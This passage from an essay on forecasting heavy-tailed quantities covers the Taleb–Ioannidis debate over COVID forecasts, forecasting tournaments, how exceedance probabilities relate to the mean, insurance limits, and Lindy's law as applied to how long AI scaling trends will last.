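Ioannidis and colleagues call the criticism of single-number forecasts a strawman, because serious modellers of lopsided quantities report a whole distribution. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agrees with Taleb that the distribution matters more than the single number, but adds that good distributions are very hard to produce. Readers can also misread a reported distribution. The political columnist John Fund, for example, attacked the epidemiologist Neil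 Ferguson's record by comparing actual deaths with the upper ends of Ferguson's ranges, which outcomes should normally fall below.

Neither side defends a single-number forecast, but they still disagree about the evidence on the tail and how to act on it. The estimate of a tail index below 1 comes from 72 historical epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues object that these are the most famous outbreaks, and that thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people without being recorded. Taleb and colleagues answer that the method is meant for studying extremes, and that the estimate hardly changes when they keep only 30 randomly chosen epidemics. Random deletion shows how much the estimate depends on individual epidemics, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the missing epidemics would mostly be small, and leaving out small events makes a tail look heavier than it is. Raising the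 threshold to a level where the historical record is complete would be a better test.

Taleb and colleagues argue that societies should stop a spreading threat early without weighing averages. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that there is always a rarer, worse case to prepare for, and that precautions can themselves cause extreme harm. They cite an estimate that long lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the organisers' summary of the debate, Ioannidis thinks that policymakers need forecasts but can't rely on the ones they have, while Taleb rejects basing decisions on single-valued forecasts.

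Taleb and colleagues also dismissed forecasting tournaments, because knowing the chance of passing a threshold isn't enough to estimate the size of what follows. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defended the tournaments in *False Dichotomy Alert*. The tournaments, sponsored by American intelligence agencies, were never meant to measure tails. They asked short-term questions about outcomes that experts thought were between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that when forecasters catch half of the real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in about 16% of the other cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. They concede that this advantage probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be before it stops being useful.

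Their better argument is that a government can't prepare fully for every possible catastrophe, so it has to set priorities, and any choice of priorities implies a judgement about how likely each catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. Refusing to state probabilities hides those judgements but doesn't remove them.

### When the total matters

That is also the argument for using the mean. Means can be added across cases, unlike medians, as with the investor's hundred stakes in the first section. Anyone who sets a budget or an insurance premium, or compares the expected damage from two risks, needs a figure that can be added this way.

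Exceedance probabilities and the mean are closely connected, because for a quantity that can't be negative

mean = ∫₀^∞ P(X > x) dx.

The mean is the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities, so the full curve gives the expected payoff, although Taleb and colleagues are right that a single probability doesn't. Forecasters can only estimate the curve up to some highest threshold, and the share of the mean that this part of the curve covers depends on the tail. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, the shares are as follows.

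| Highest threshold | Share of the mean, α = 1.5 | Share of the mean, α = 1.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 34% |
| 100 | 93% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 73% |

Good probabilities for thresholds up to 100 are nearly enough to set a budget when α = 1.5, but they miss half of the total when α = 1.13.

An insurer can avoid the problem by covering each loss only up to a limit T. Its expected payout is then the area under the survival curve up to T, which is finite for any tail. The expected payout still depends heavily on the limit. With a tail index of 0.74, which Henderson and colleagues estimated for cyber events that hit many customers, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 times the smallest loss roughly doubles the expected payout, from 9.9 to 20.3 times that loss. The policyholder or the state bears any loss above the limit.

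### Lindy's law

A forecaster who doesn't understand a trend at all could use Lindy's law to predict that it will last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander applied the law to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), written against people who expect AI progress to level off soon. Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019 and expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

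The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend of age t lasts more than k times t in total only if that share is below 1/k, so

P(total length > k·t) = 1/k.

This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 and a minimum of t, the trend's current age. The chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts less than nine years in total is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%, which is Alexander's figure.

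For a Pareto distribution with α = 1, the median remaining time is seven years, but the mean is infinite. Alexander states the law once as what happens "on average" and once as a median prediction, and these need different distributions. When α is above 1, the mean remaining time is t/(α − 1), where t is the time elapsed so far, so the mean equals t only when α is 2. At α = 2, the median remaining time is 2.9 years, and the chance of an end within two years is 40%, compared with 22% at α = 1. The variance is infinite in both cases.

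The distribution also gives odd results at long horizons. With α = 1, it gives the trend a 10% chance of continuing for another 63 years, although the supply of chips, power and money would limit AI scaling long before then. Alexander accepts that an explicit model of the process, when available, is better than the law. He asks anyone who predicts an early end to supply such a model or explain why they reject the default.

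Alexander argues against early predictions of levelling off by citing United Nations birth-rate projections, forecasts of solar power, and the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. In each case the trend continued past the point where it was predicted to level off. Alexander picked these examples as famous failures, so they show that such predictions can fail badly but not how often they do. Airspeed records, another of his examples, did level off, at about 3,500 km/h after several generations of engines.

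The most serious difficulty is deciding when the trend began. Capability gains sped up in about April 2024, and under Alexander's version of the law, that trend has a 43% chance, as of December 2026, of ending within two years. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026, and under the same rule that trend has a 71% chance.
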